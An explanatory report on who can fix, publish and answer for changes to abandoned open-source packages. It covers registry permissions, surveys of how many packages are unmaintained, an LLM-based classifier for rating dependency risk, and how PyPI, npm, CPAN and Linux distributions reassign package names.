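# Accountability when AI agents maintain abandoned software packages

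## How a software package is changed, published and installed

Most programs contain a lot of code that their authors did not write. A small web application may install several hundred packages. A package is a unit of software published under a name and version number so that other software can install and use it. Most packages are open source, which means that anyone may read, copy and change the code. Each has one or more maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes or publish releases. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some eventually stop responding. The package is then called an abandoned package, but it remains available and programs continue to install it.

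AI agents have made this more pressing. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as editing code, running tests and proposing changes. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and gives it accounts and permissions. Agents can now find flaws in packages that nobody has examined for years, write the fixes and prepare releases. Andrew Nesbitt (2026) writes in *Weekend at Bernie's*, an essay on unmaintained packages, that asking a model what is wrong with a package costs almost nothing. A fix can protect every program that uses the package, or harm them all if it is bad. Who can make such a change, who checks it and who answers for the damage depend on how code reaches a user's machine.

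### Packages and the software that depends on them

A registry is a service that stores packages and controls which accounts may publish under each name. JavaScript developers mostly use npm, which belongs to the code-hosting company GitHub; Python developers use PyPI. To use a package, a developer adds its name to a file called a manifest, and an installation tool fetches the code from the registry. The developer's project is then a dependent of that package, and the package is a dependency of the project. The package usually has its own dependencies, and those have others. In the resulting graph, a program may rely on code several steps away that its developers have never heard of.

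Nesbitt (2026) complains in *A GitHub for maintainers* that maintainers also get little help from code-hosting sites in finding out who depends on their packages, and that they learn a release has broken dependent software when the angry reports arrive.

A manifest normally names a range of acceptable versions. Under npm's recommended convention, a version has three numbers. A bug fix that breaks nothing raises the last number (1.0.0 to 1.0.1), a compatible new feature raises the middle one (1.1.0), and a change that may break existing users raises the first (2.0.0). A manifest entry of ~1.0.4 accepts only later bug fixes, ^1.0.4 also accepts compatible features, and an asterisk accepts any version.

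With version ranges alone, two installations of the same program a week apart could fetch different code. Developers therefore keep a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package in the dependency graph. Later installations use those versions even if newer ones are available, as npm's *package-lock.json* page explains. This protects the program from a bad new release, but it also means that a security fix within the accepted range arrives only when someone updates the lockfile.

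An abandoned package can also keep users from installing fixes to packages that are still maintained. *Patching and forking in package managers* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a Ruby developer who wanted version 3 of the openssl package. Another package in his program, web-push, accepted only version 2. A newer web-push existed, but it needed a newer version of jwt, which four other packages ruled out. None of the four had published a release in years. The openssl version he wanted was on the registry, but he couldn't install it because of old version limits in other packages' manifests.

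### From an edit to an installed copy

Suppose a contributor finds a bug in a maintained package. She copies the source code from its public repository, corrects the faulty lines, adds a test and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone with write access to the repository may merge or reject. Automated tests run against the change, and a maintainer reads it. If the project has only one maintainer, no one else reviews it. If he is satisfied, he merges the change, which corrects the source code in the repository, but users do not have the fix yet.

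The next step is the build, which turns the source into the file that the registry will distribute. Some maintainers still do this on their own computers, but many now use an automated workflow on the code-hosting site. In the GitHub example in npm's *Trusted publishers* guide, the workflow starts when someone attaches a version label, or tag, to the source. A fresh machine then fetches the code and its dependencies, builds the package, runs the tests and sends the result to npm. For a public package built this way from a public repository, npm by default also issues a provenance attestation, a signed record of which source and build system produced the release. Users can check this record to confirm which repository the file came from, but not whether anyone read the code.

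Publication makes the new version available under the package's name. Since May 2026 npm has offered the option of staged publishing, which GitHub announced in *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). The finished file waits in a queue until a human maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Since September, according to *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can approve a staged package only after a malware scan has finished. Maintainers decide how carefully to review the file themselves, because the identity check confirms only that an account holder was present. npm's *Staged publishing* guide explains how to download and inspect the waiting file, but it also describes a feature, which npm is still rolling out, for approving up to 100 packages with a single identity check.

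Installation is the last step, and it can happen long after a new version is published. *Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation* (2023) found that packages took 1.17 days on average to release a security fix, while their dependents took 192.5 days to adopt it. The release time is short largely because people customarily report flaws to maintainers privately, so the fix is ready when the flaw is made public. This requires a maintainer who reads the report. The average also excludes packages that never release a fix, so it is a poor guide to abandoned packages.

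### Write access and publish rights

Merging and publishing require separate permissions. Write access, which is managed on the code-hosting site, lets a person change the source. The registry manages publish rights, which let an account release new versions under the package's name. The same person often holds both, so it is easy to mistake them for a single permission.

Even when a project's code repository and release process both work, a fix can reach the repository long before users can install it. *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes* (2019) describes a security fix in socket.io, a library for network communication. The project merged the fix on 27 April 2012 and released it on 25 July, 89 days later. During that time, anyone, including attackers, could read the corrected code, while users who installed the package from npm still got the old version.

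When the holder of a package's publish rights has gone, merged fixes may never be published. Nesbitt calls this "maintained-not-shipping" in *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*, his catalogue of how projects fail. Contributors keep merging fixes, but the only account that can publish belonged to a defunct company, or its owner has lost the device that proves their identity. The conditions for this are common. Nesbitt counted 1,414 heavily used packages that had exactly one account with publish rights and whose projects were archived, unresponsive or barely developed.

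PyCrypto, a Python encryption library, is one such case. It contained a flaw that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory and run their own code. A user reported it to Gentoo, a Linux distribution, in March 2016. Gentoo's *Heap-buffer overflow in ALGobject structure* (2016) records that in December one of the distribution's developers confirmed the flaw and pointed to a fix already in PyCrypto's own repository, as well as a discussion that described the project as dead. In January 2017 Gentoo stopped waiting for a release and added the fix to its own copy, and Debian's *CVE-2013-7459* page lists patched versions for that distribution too. PyPI never received a fixed version. The vulnerability database OSV lists the fix in the repository but marks every version on PyPI, up to the last, 2.6.1, as affected. A Gentoo user and a PyPI user could therefore install the same version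 of the library and get different code, with the flaw fixed only in Gentoo's copy.

Succession arrangements tend to cover control of a package's repository but not permission to publish the package. GitHub lets users name a successor who can take over their public repositories after their death, but Nesbitt (2026) points out in *How open source projects change hands* that this does not cover the registry accounts that publish from those repositories, and that no registry has an equivalent.

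Automated publishing narrows the separation. Once an owner has told npm to accept releases from a particular workflow, anyone who can start that workflow can publish a release without an npm account. In npm's example, pushing a tag is enough, unless the project has restricted who may create tags. So a package whose owner set this up before disappearing may still be able to ship fixes if someone else has write access. An intruder who gained that access could publish a release the same way. If the owner allowed the workflow only to stage releases, a human owner must still approve each one, so when the sole owner is gone, releases remain in the queue.

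### What accountability means

Holding one of these permissions is different from having to answer for its use. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007), a paper about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is precise enough to test cases against.

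For Bovens, the last condition, the possibility of consequences, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. Nobody has to actually impose the consequences. They can be as formal as a fine or as informal as a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may bring them about. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. A public repository with a full history and signed attestations therefore provides material for an account, but somebody must still be able to demand one.

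Authorship, technical control and legal liability are easily mistaken for accountability. Authorship is a fact about who wrote the code. A maintainer who merges a stranger's patch wrote none of it but may still have to explain why he accepted it. Technical control is the power to make or stop a change. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, since orders, incentives and laws also direct conduct without requiring anyone to justify anything. A package owner who has vanished has technical control without accountability, because only he can publish and nobody can get an answer from him. Legal liability concerns what a court can order someone to pay or do. Courts are one kind of forum, and Bovens also lists political, administrative, professional and social ones.

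Open-source licences commonly disclaim responsibility for the software. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Sharma, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a 2025 workshop at Carnegie Mellon University nevertheless thought projects owe their dependents a "weak accountability", a baseline expectation that the software be usable. The workshop left open what exactly maintainers are accountable for, and how responsibility should be divided when AI does part of the maintenance. This expectation only partly meets Bovens's definition of accountability. Users can question a maintainer in public and judge the reply, and a maintainer who values his reputation has something to lose, unlike one who has abandoned the package.

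Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider can hardly tell who should answer for it. When the people belong to one organisation, a forum can hold the organisation, its head or in some cases any member to account, or it can judge each person by their own contribution. A change to a package may pass through an operator, a reviewer, a publisher and the developers of a dependent program, who have no common employer and have never communicated. There may then be no organisation or head to hold to account, so the forum has to do the laborious work of establishing what each person did.

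### One flaw and four routes to users

An invented example illustrates this division of power. A JavaScript library of about two hundred lines parses text by splitting a string into labelled fields. Its latest version on npm is 1.4.2. One person wrote it, and she alone has write access to the repository and publish rights on the registry. She has not replied to anyone for three years. Thousands of projects depend on the library, most of them through some other package. A company that uses it has an agent examine its dependencies, and the agent finds that a crafted string will send the parser into an endless loop and freeze the program. The agent writes a six-line patch and a test, which passes.

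The company can now send the patch to the original project as a pull request, ask to take over the package's name, publish a fork (a copy developed separately, normally under a new name), or leave each downstream user to apply the patch locally.

Anyone, including the company, can easily propose the change in a pull request, but only the owner can merge it and publish the result as 1.4.3. If she did, the fix would be available to every dependent whose version range allows bug fixes, with no edit to any manifest. Since she is absent, the patch sits unmerged in public view, where an attacker can use it to find the flaw.

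If the company took over the package's name, it could publish 1.4.3 itself and reach the same dependents. The owner could arrange this in a minute by adding another account. If she does not, the registry's staff decide, and their willingness to transfer a name varies greatly between registries. npm has a single level of access to a package, so a new owner can publish any version with any content, not just the six-line change, and can add or remove other owners. The dependents' maintainers have no say in the transfer, and if they accept bug fixes automatically, they may install the new owner's code without learning that the package has changed hands.

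A fork needs nobody's consent. The company copies the code, publishes it under a new name and has full control of what it ships. What it lacks is the users. As Nesbitt observes, the original keeps its name on the registry, and with it every manifest and lockfile that refers to it. Power over adoption lies with the maintainers of the dependents, each of whom must decide to switch. Where the library sits several steps down the graph, a program's developers may have to wait for the maintainer of some package in between, who may be absent too, or tell their own tools to substitute the fork. The Ruby package httpclient went without a release from 2016 to 2025 while the security certificates bundled inside it expired, and according to Nesbitt everyone who needed a working version had to maintain a fork of their own. (The language Go works differently. A package's name there includes the address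 of its repository, so no separate registry account exists to hand over, but a fork still has a new address.)

Local patching leaves the decision to each downstream user. Some JavaScript tools have built-in support for it. With pnpm, a developer edits an extracted copy of the package, and the tool saves the difference and reapplies it at every installation. In other languages, developers may have to point the manifest at a private copy or keep the whole source in their own repository. The agent's patch could spread this way as a file that anyone may take, and the company would have no control over who does. Linux distributions also patch packages, as Gentoo did with PyCrypto. Their packagers, who have no counterpart in language registries, decide for everyone who installs from the distribution.

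A local patch is also hard to detect. The lockfile may still list version 1.4.2, and Nesbitt warns that auditing tools and software inventories that rely on it will report the unpatched version. The company's security team would keep receiving warnings about a flaw that its agent had already fixed, and if the six-line patch contained a mistake of its own, no inventory would show which programs were running it.

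## How many widely used packages have nobody maintaining them

Estimates of the share of widely used packages that nobody maintains range from about one in eight to more than half. The estimates vary mostly because researchers count different things. Some count packages whose maintainers don't reply, and others count packages with no new releases. They also start from different sets of packages.

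### Nesbitt's survey of 5,874 repositories

In May 2026 Nesbitt published a count based on ecosyste.ms, a database of packages and their dependents that he helps build. He took the most used packages in each of sixteen package managers, ranked by a blend of downloads and dependents. The sample had 8,606 packages built from 5,874 source repositories, and his percentages are shares of the repositories.

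A forty-line package may have no recent commits (recorded changes to the source) because it is finished, so instead of counting inactive repositories, he looked for signs that somebody would respond. For each repository he collected a year of commits, pull requests and issues, which are the reports and requests that users file. He also recorded who had closed or merged anything, who held publish rights, when the last release came out and any security advisories.

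Nesbitt then sorted the repositories into four categories. An active repository had regular commits by humans, or a release, in the past year. A dormant one had little or no development, but someone with write access had closed an issue, merged a pull request or pushed a commit, so a fix could plausibly get in. He called a repository dead if its owner had archived it, which makes it read-only and puts a banner on its page, or if people had filed issues or pull requests during the year and nobody with write access had done anything. A repository was unknown if nobody had filed anything and nothing had happened, because no one had tested whether the owner would answer.

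Of the repositories, 48.8% were active, 20.2% dormant, 12.1% dead and 18.9% unknown. Owners had archived 322 of the 713 dead repositories, and the other 391 still accepted contributions. During the year, 321 of those 391 received at least one issue from a human, and 243 received at least one pull request but merged none.

These tests can make packages look either more or less abandoned than they are. A quiet repository counts as dead after one unanswered question, even if its owner ignores feature requests but would fix a security hole. In a dormant repository, someone may be closing issues but lack the right to publish new versions of the package. The active category can also include projects that get only superficial maintenance. In his catalogue of failing projects, Nesbitt describes a "burnout plateau", in which a maintainer merges typo fixes and routine version updates but leaves anything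 that needs a design decision or debugging open for years.

Across the whole set, Nesbitt also found 110 published security advisories that list no patched version. Some concern packages that were unmaintained long before anyone reported the flaw. The count leaves out flaws that were fixed in a repository but never in a release, so it understates how many known flaws users cannot remove by updating.

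### How the definition sets the answer

The share of repositories counted as unmaintained ranges from 5.5% to 51.2%, depending on the definition. Only 322 of the 5,874 repositories (5.5%) have an archive banner, which is the owner's own declaration that maintenance has ended. Adding those where people asked for something and got no response brings the share to 12.1%. Nobody tested the unknown repositories, so there is a case for leaving them out of the total, which raises the share to 14.9% (12.1 divided by the remaining 81.1). If all the untested owners have gone, the share is 31.0%. Counting every repository that is not active gives 51.2%, but this includes dormant projects, where someone did respond.

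The choice also changes how the registries compare. The shares below follow from Nesbitt's counts for seven ecosystems.

| Ecosystem | Repositories | Dead, share of all | Dead, share of those tested | Not active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 1,599 | 11.3% | 15.8% | 63.9% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 683 | 10.8% | 12.8% | 49.2% |
| Cargo (Rust) | 580 | 11.9% | 13.0% | 37.1% |
| Go | 530 | 20.2% | 25.7% | 64.5% |
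| PyPI (Python) | 458 | 8.1% | 8.3% | 26.9% |
| Maven (Java) | 370 | 7.3% | 9.1% | 36.8% |
| Julia | 173 | 21.4% | 35.2% | 80.3% |

On the strictest count, npm is in the middle, close to Ruby and Rust. On the loosest, npm is almost level with Go, because npm's most used packages include hundreds of tiny utilities that nobody ever files issues about. Nesbitt suspects that Go's high share comes partly from repositories that moved. The old address keeps working, so developers who depend on it have no reason to notice the move.

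15% is probably the figure to start from when estimating whether a security report would get an answer. It assumes that the untested repositories resemble the tested ones, but they may well be worse, since they had no activity for a year. Reports go unanswered less often among the npm packages with the most dependents. *What About Our Bug?* studied 30,340 bug reports across 500 of these packages and found that the median project responded to 70% of its reports.

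### From dependency links to exposed projects

Packages from the dead repositories have about 290 million dependents in total, but a project that depends on ten of these packages is counted ten times. The packages at the top of Nesbitt's dead list are nearly all small npm utilities, such as fast-deep-equal and require-directory. Each has three to five million dependents, and many of the same projects probably depend on several of them. The number of distinct projects could be anywhere from a few million to 290 million. The total also doesn't measure users, since a project may be a student's exercise or a program that millions of people run.

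Most dependencies also point to a small share of packages. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software Package Registries* (Mens and Decan, 2024) reports that in seven registries between 2012 and 2016, fewer than 17% of the packages that others required accounted for more than 80% of all dependency links. The share of packages that are abandoned is therefore a poor guide to the share of software at risk.

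*Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* (Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, 2025) identified 4,108 widely used packages that became abandoned between 2015 and 2020. About two million public projects had listed one of them as a dependency at some point. From a random sample of 60,000 of these projects, the researchers estimated that 283,207 still depended directly on a package when its maintenance stopped. Only 78,023 of those made any commit afterwards, an average of 19 projects per abandoned package. This count excludes indirect dependents, which are far more numerous, and private code.

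### Abandonment over time on npm and Maven

Miller and colleagues classed 4,108 of 28,100 widely used npm packages, or 15%, as abandoned. They started with the 36,164 packages that had reached 10,000 downloads in at least one month of the six years studied. They then removed 940 that shared a repository with other packages, and another 7,124 that never had more than ten commits, issue comments and issue closures combined in a year. A package counted as abandoned if its maintainers had archived the repository or said in the README, the project's introductory page, that it was abandoned. It also counted if at least two years of regular work were followed by two years with no activity.

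The match with the 15% from Nesbitt's data is a coincidence. His figure is the share of tested repositories that were unresponsive at one moment, while Miller and colleagues counted packages that became abandoned during a six-year period. Their figure is also a lower bound, because a project that fades slowly never meets the activity test. The test also needs two years of data before and after abandonment, so it could only detect abandonment in the middle two years of the period. Miller and colleagues removed 7,124 low-activity packages, which resemble Nesbitt's unknown category. Adding them back to the total would make the abandoned share 11.7% if all of them still had maintainers and 31.9% if none did.

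*Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues, 2025) examined Maven, the main registry for Java, and counted a library as abandoned if it had no release in the two years before September 2024. By that test, 206,768 of 403,048 libraries (51%) were abandoned, much higher than Nesbitt's figure of 7.3% for the most used Maven packages. About a quarter of the libraries created in each year from 2015 to 2021 had their last release within a year of their first.

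Both can be right, because Hasan and colleagues included almost every library with more than one release, whether or not anyone used it, and their test counts a finished library as abandoned even if its owner is still attentive. They defend counting releases because unreleased work never reaches people who install from the registry, as happened with PyCrypto. The two-year limit is also fairly reliable. Only 6.6% of the libraries, about 26,600, had ever gone more than two years between releases, which suggests that very roughly one in nine libraries that go that long without a release later publishes another. Frequent past releases are little reassurance, however, since 21% of the abandoned libraries had averaged more than two a month.

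The higher percentages from 2019 are now out of date. Vaidya, De Carli and colleagues found in *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) that 61% of npm packages and 57% of PyPI packages had no release in the previous twelve months. They warned that this measure would overstate abandonment, because many npm packages are only a few lines long and may be complete. npm held about 800,000 packages at the time. By October 2024 it held 4.9 million, according to Mens and Decan.

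### A maintenance score for Debian packages

Security teams often measure risk by version lag, which is how far the installed version of a package trails the newest one. An abandoned package looks excellent on this measure, because no newer version will ever appear. Panter and Eisty (2026), in *MALTA*, proposed a score from 0 to 1 to correct for this, and applied it to 11,047 packages in the Linux distribution Debian whose upstream projects (the originals from which Debian takes the software) are on GitHub:

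score = 0.55 × activity + 0.35 × responsiveness + 0.10 × metadata

Panter and Eisty calculate the activity value by dividing the rate of substantive commits over the latest 18 months by the rate over the 24 months before that, capping the ratio at 1, and multiplying it by e^(−t/180), where t is the number of days since the last such commit. For responsiveness, they take the share of recent pull requests that maintainers merged or closed, then reduce it if those decisions were slow, and again if the remaining requests have waited a long time. The metadata value combines several signs of popularity with a low number of open issues, and drops by 70% if the owner has archived the repository. A package scoring below 0.40 counts as high risk, and one below 0.20 as effectively abandoned.

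A hypothetical package shows how strict the MALTA scale is. It averaged two commits a month for two years, then one every two months, and its last commit was 180 days ago. Its activity value is 0.25 × e^(−1), or 0.09. The maintainer settled four of ten pull requests, typically within 45 days, and the other six have typically waited 90 days. Its responsiveness value is 0.4 × (1 − 45/180) × (1 − 90/180), or 0.15. With a metadata value of 0.5, its total score is 0.15. Nesbitt would class the package as active or dormant because someone still answers pull requests, but its MALTA score makes it effectively abandoned.

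Of the Debian packages, 9,918 were low risk by version lag, but 62.2% of those were high risk on the new score. This is good evidence that version lag cannot detect abandonment. The evidence for the 62.2% figure is weaker, because the study had no commit history from before the evaluation date for 3,056 packages and assumed about ten years of inactivity for them. At least half of the low-lag packages in the lowest band have this assumed value.

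Panter and Eisty also tested the score against archived repositories, after removing the archive flag from the formula. It rated 90.9% of them high risk, but also 55.3% of unarchived ones. Many abandoned projects never get archived, as Panter and Eisty point out, but a threshold that is too strict would also produce a rate that high. The score also covers only the upstream project, and Debian's packagers may still patch their own copy. The archive flag needs no interpretation, and the two surveys found it at almost the same rate, on 5.7% of the Debian sample and 5.5% of Nesbitt's repositories.

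### Sole maintainers and the projects that recover

A package is most at risk of abandonment when one person does all the work. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) measured this risk in 1,932 popular GitHub projects using the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose loss would put a project in serious trouble. It was estimated as the size of the smallest group of people who were the main contributors to at least half the files. The truck factor was one in 57% of projects and two in another 25%.

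Unlike the truck factor, which is based on who wrote the code, Nesbitt's count of 1,414 packages with a single publishing account is based on who can publish them. He also found 156 dormant repositories in which only one person with write access had done anything all year. He worries more about the dormant group than the dead one, because it is larger and many of its projects would have nobody maintaining them if one person left.

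Avelino and colleagues found that every core developer had left in 315 (16%) of the projects they studied. New core developers then revived 128 (41%) of these, and a single new core developer was enough in 86% of the recoveries. In 52% of the revived projects, all the new core developers had contributed before the others left. In 41%, all were newcomers, and the rest had both. Nearly two thirds of the recoveries began within a year.

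The researchers emailed the people who had taken over, and 33 replied. Their most common reason for taking over was that they used the software themselves. The main obstacle was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting access to the main repository, sometimes because the maintainers who could grant it were absent.

The 41% figure is probably too optimistic for abandoned packages in general. Avelino and colleagues treated a developer as gone only if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. This leaves out projects whose only developer stopped and which nobody else worked on afterward. The study also excluded projects whose owners had labelled them unmaintained.

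Long absences can also end without a new maintainer taking over, because the original developer returns. About 18% of the core developers in the same data had at some point come back after more than a year away. *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers, cites a study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break. A year of silence is therefore a reasonable cause for concern about a package, but only weak evidence that its owner has left for good.

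### How dependents respond

Most projects keep a dependency after it is abandoned. Miller and colleagues followed 2,288 projects that were still active when a package they used directly lost its maintainer. By September 2023 only 419 of them, 18%, had removed it, after an average of 13.5 months. Projects installed ordinary updates at a similar rate, 17%, but 44% installed a security patch. Both update figures exclude projects whose version ranges accepted the new version automatically. Projects can't respond to abandonment automatically, because someone has to find a replacement, switch to a fork or copy the code, and then maintain the result.

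Projects that kept their other dependencies current were more likely to act on an abandoned one. Tools such as Dependabot, which monitor dependencies and propose updates, made no significant difference, perhaps because they report new versions and known flaws but not absent maintainers. *We Feel Like We're Winging It* (2023), an interview study of 33 developers who had dealt with abandoned dependencies, found that developers often tried several strategies for the same dependency.

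After adjusting for differences between projects, Miller and colleagues found that dependents were, at any given time, 1.58 times as likely to remove a package whose maintainers had announced they were stopping work as one whose maintainers had gone quiet. They recommend that maintainers post such a notice as their last act, since it takes almost no effort. But only someone with access to the repository can post it there, and an owner who has already disappeared won't. More than half of Nesbitt's dead repositories have no archive banner.

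### Finished software

Counts like these can include software that is simply complete. A function that pads a string or compares two objects may need no changes for a decade. Courtney Miller, who led the npm study, acknowledged this in an interview for the podcast Sustain, *Courtney Miller on Maintainer Burnout and Software Abandonment* (2026). "If left pad is abandoned, who cares?" she asked, referring to a tiny string-padding package. She also said that abandonment has no single right definition.

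The objection is strongest against measures of activity. Suppose a perfect forty-line package has had no commits during the MALTA evaluation period and nobody has sent it a pull request. Its activity is zero and its responsiveness is undefined, so Panter and Eisty divide the metadata term by the remaining weights. The package can score at most 0.10 ÷ 0.65, or 0.15, which always means effective abandonment. Nesbitt would class the same package as unknown, which describes the evidence more accurately.

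The argument that a package is finished is much weaker against the claim that nobody would respond. A package can be both finished and abandoned, and it needs a maintainer once someone discovers a flaw. Avelino and colleagues read the README pages of the 187 projects that never recovered and found only one described as feature-complete, and its maintainers still fixed bugs. Those were mostly sizeable projects, though, with a median of 85 files, so they are a poor guide to forty-line utilities.

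Nesbitt offered more direct evidence in July 2026 on the same podcast, in *Andrew Nesbitt on AI, Transitive Dependencies, and the New Open Source Security Crunch* (2026). He described tests of about 3,000 critical abandoned projects, roughly half of which had serious vulnerabilities. The May survey contained about 3,000 repositories that were not active, so he was probably using the broadest definition of "abandoned", which includes projects where someone still answers. Whether an attacker could exploit a particular flaw also depends on how each program calls the package. Even so, if the rate is anywhere near half, years without a reported flaw are no evidence that a quiet package is sound, because perhaps nobody has looked for one.

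### Which abandonments matter to a given user

A developer with several hundred dependencies cannot investigate every inactive one, and would soon ignore a tool that warned about all of them. Miller, He and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Abandabot*, interviewed 22 maintainers to find out what makes the abandonment of some packages worse than that of others. The maintainers cared about how deeply their own code relied on the package, whether a good replacement existed, how important the package's job was, and how soon changes elsewhere would force them to act. For example, a plug-in for the TypeScript language has to keep up with changes to the language, while left-pad can stay as it is for years.

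The researchers then built a classifier around a large language model. For each project and dependency, the program collects both READMEs, the project's manifest, and up to fifty places in the code where the dependency appears, each with ten surrounding lines. The model outputs a score from 1 to 5 for each of the four considerations, an explanation, and a yes or no on whether abandonment would matter. In the paper's example, Puppeteer, a dependency that controls a web browser, scored 5 for importance, 5 for depth of use, 3 for the difficulty of finding an alternative and 2 for outside pressure, and the final output was yes.

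To evaluate the classifier, 124 maintainers each judged three dependencies of their own projects, first unaided and then after reading the model's reasoning. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights the "matters" and "does not matter" answers equally, so a classifier cannot score well by always choosing the more common one. Random guessing scores about 0.5. The classifier scored 0.682 against the unaided judgements and 0.840 against the later ones. The researchers treat these scores as lower and upper bounds because people tend to agree with an answer they have just read.

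Even the higher score measures only agreement with what maintainers expect to happen, and nobody has yet checked those expectations against the harm that followed real abandonments. The classifier covers only the dependencies listed in a project's own manifest, while many of the neglected packages that worry Nesbitt are several levels further down the dependency graph. It also rates importance for one project at a time. Thousands of maintainers could each correctly decide that a forty-line utility matters little to their project, so none would have a reason to replace it or offer to take it over, even though a single flaw in it would expose them all.

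## How registries and Linux distributions reassign abandoned packages

Where an abandoned package is hosted determines whether someone who offers to maintain it can get publish rights for its name.

| Where the package is | What can happen if its owner does not answer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | A volunteer can get the name after meeting several conditions | Registry staff |
| npm (JavaScript) | The name stays with the owner | Nobody hears claims based on inactivity |
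| crates.io (Rust) | The name stays with the owner | Nobody hears claims based on inactivity |
| CPAN (Perl) | A volunteer can become a co-maintainer if the owner has disappeared | Registry administrators |
| Hackage (Haskell) | A volunteer can join the maintainers after a public notice | Registry administrators |
| CRAN (R) | Anyone can take over a package that CRAN has marked as orphaned | CRAN |
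| Debian | The package becomes orphaned, or a volunteer applies to salvage it | Debian's own members |
| Fedora | Any packager can claim an orphaned package | The packager who claims it |
| Arch User Repository | A user can request the package after two weeks of silence | Arch, in some cases automatically |

### Handovers by a willing owner

Most handovers are private. The owner picks a successor, does whatever vetting they think necessary, and changes the account permissions. npm's *Transferring a package from a user account to another user account* describes the recipient as a "trusted" user, but npm leaves the owner to decide whom to trust. The owner of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, gave it to an attacker who had emailed and offered to maintain it. Owners cannot transfer an npm package to another account if its name begins with a scope (the name of an account or organisation),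 so the successor has to create a new package, and projects that depend on the old one have to switch to it.

A successor who already works on the source may still lack the registry login. *Maintainer succession in open source* (Robertson, 2026) describes this happening with PHP_CodeSniffer, a tool that checks the style of PHP code. In December 2023 its maintainer, Juliette Reinders Folmer, could commit code but had no login for Packagist, the main PHP registry. The company that held the repository declined to move it, so she forked the project. The package kept its name when maintenance moved to the new repository, so users didn't have to switch to a package with a different name, as they usually do after a fork.

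Owners with no successor in mind can advertise for one. CPAN has the oldest system for this. Its permissions file lists who controls each module, and an owner can add a fictitious user to the list, either HANDOFF to ask for a successor or NEEDHELP to ask for co-maintainers. If the listed owner is ADOPTME, the module is available for adoption. A program can find every module on offer by reading this one file.

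RubyGems introduced a similar system at the end of 2021 and has since withdrawn it. An owner could post an "ownership call" with a note saying whether they wanted to leave or only wanted help. According to *Rubygems Adoptions* (sonalkr132, 2022), the site listed all the calls on one page, any registered user could apply, and the owner received the applications in a daily email. Users could also request ownership of a package with no call, but only if it had gone a year without an update and had fewer than 10,000 downloads in total, a limit that ruled out every widely used package. The owner also had to approve each request, so the system did nothing about owners who had disappeared, as sonalkr132 acknowledged.

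An owner can also close a package down, and registries support this better than they support succession. On Packagist, the owner can mark a package as abandoned and name a replacement, which PHP's installation tool then shows in a warning at every install. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, also lets owners suggest an alternative, and Maven has a relocation notice for packages that have moved. PyPI has let owners archive their projects since 2025, according to its review of the year (PyPI, 2025). The Rust registry goes further by letting owners delete packages under certain conditions, and Bieniek (2025), in *crates.io*, lists unmaintained packages among those that owners may want to delete.

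These notices encourage dependents to drop the package, as Miller and colleagues found, but they give nobody the right to fix the original.

### PyPI's three tests of abandonment

PyPI has the most formal procedure for taking a name away from a silent owner. *PEP 541* (Langa, 2017) set out the rules, which the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that runs PyPI, adopted in March 2018. They are still on PyPI's *Name Retention* page. Some transfers came earlier. In *PEP 541 - Accepted*, Python's creator, van Rossum (2018), recalled that the type checker mypy had taken over the name of an old, inactive project whose owner never replied to email.

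The person who wants the name first emails the owner and opens an issue on the project's repository, if there is one. If that fails, the person files a public request with PyPI. The registry's staff then try at least three times to reach the owner themselves, using the address on the owner's account, the author's address in the package and any address in its documentation. If the owner hasn't replied after six weeks, the staff stop trying.

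PyPI counts a project as abandoned only if the owner is unreachable, there has been no release for twelve months, and the owner has shown no activity on the project's home page. This test is narrower than Nesbitt's test for dead repositories, which was based on whether anyone with write access had responded to users, because PyPI's staff look for the owner specifically. A project whose volunteers merge fixes every week could therefore qualify as abandoned if the only person able to publish them has vanished. An owner who answers email can keep the name indefinitely without releasing anything.

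Besides proving abandonment, the candidate must show that their own attempts at contact failed, demonstrate improvements on their own fork, and explain why publishing that fork under a different name would not be acceptable. For a library like the two-hundred-line parser, the company could argue that most dependents install it through other packages and would never learn of the fork. PyPI's staff may still refuse if they have other reservations. Someone who wants the name for an unrelated project must also show that the new project is notable and that download figures suggest nobody uses the old one.

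A working group at the foundation has the final say in disputes, and it can reassign or remove a project even when the case does not meet every condition. It needs that discretion because the conditions fit some common cases badly. In *A case PEP 541 does not seem to cover*, a discussion among Python developers, one maintainer described a package whose owner, Michael Foord, had died. Foord had given him permission to upload releases but not full control. Because he kept releasing new versions, the project did not count as abandoned under the rules, yet the request form still had a question about how he had tried to contact the owner. Another participant had got full control of a similar package that met only two of the three conditions. PyPI's administrators decide such cases one at a time. One participant drafted a rule that would let an active maintainer replace an unreachable owner and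 would accept an obituary in place of failed emails.

The time this takes has varied widely. *Dispatch from PyPI Land* (Maria, 2026) reports that name requests were 16 months behind when Maria became PyPI's first support specialist in July 2024. PyPI's review of 2025 mentions a nine-month backlog, perhaps measured later. By December 2025 the backlog was gone, and a first response took about a week. Staff handled more than 500 requests that year, but neither account gives the number of candidates who got the name. With a week for the first response and six weeks for contacting the owner, a simple case would now take about two months.

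The improvement depends heavily on one paid position. Before that position existed, the foundation's director of infrastructure ranked name requests last among six kinds of work, below account recovery, in the discussion *Is PEP 541 still the correct solution?*. The director reasoned that a candidate can always "choose another name", so the requests would stay at the bottom of the list even if PyPI hired support staff. Choosing another name works for someone starting a new project, but it is much less helpful to someone trying to get a security fix to the users of an old one.

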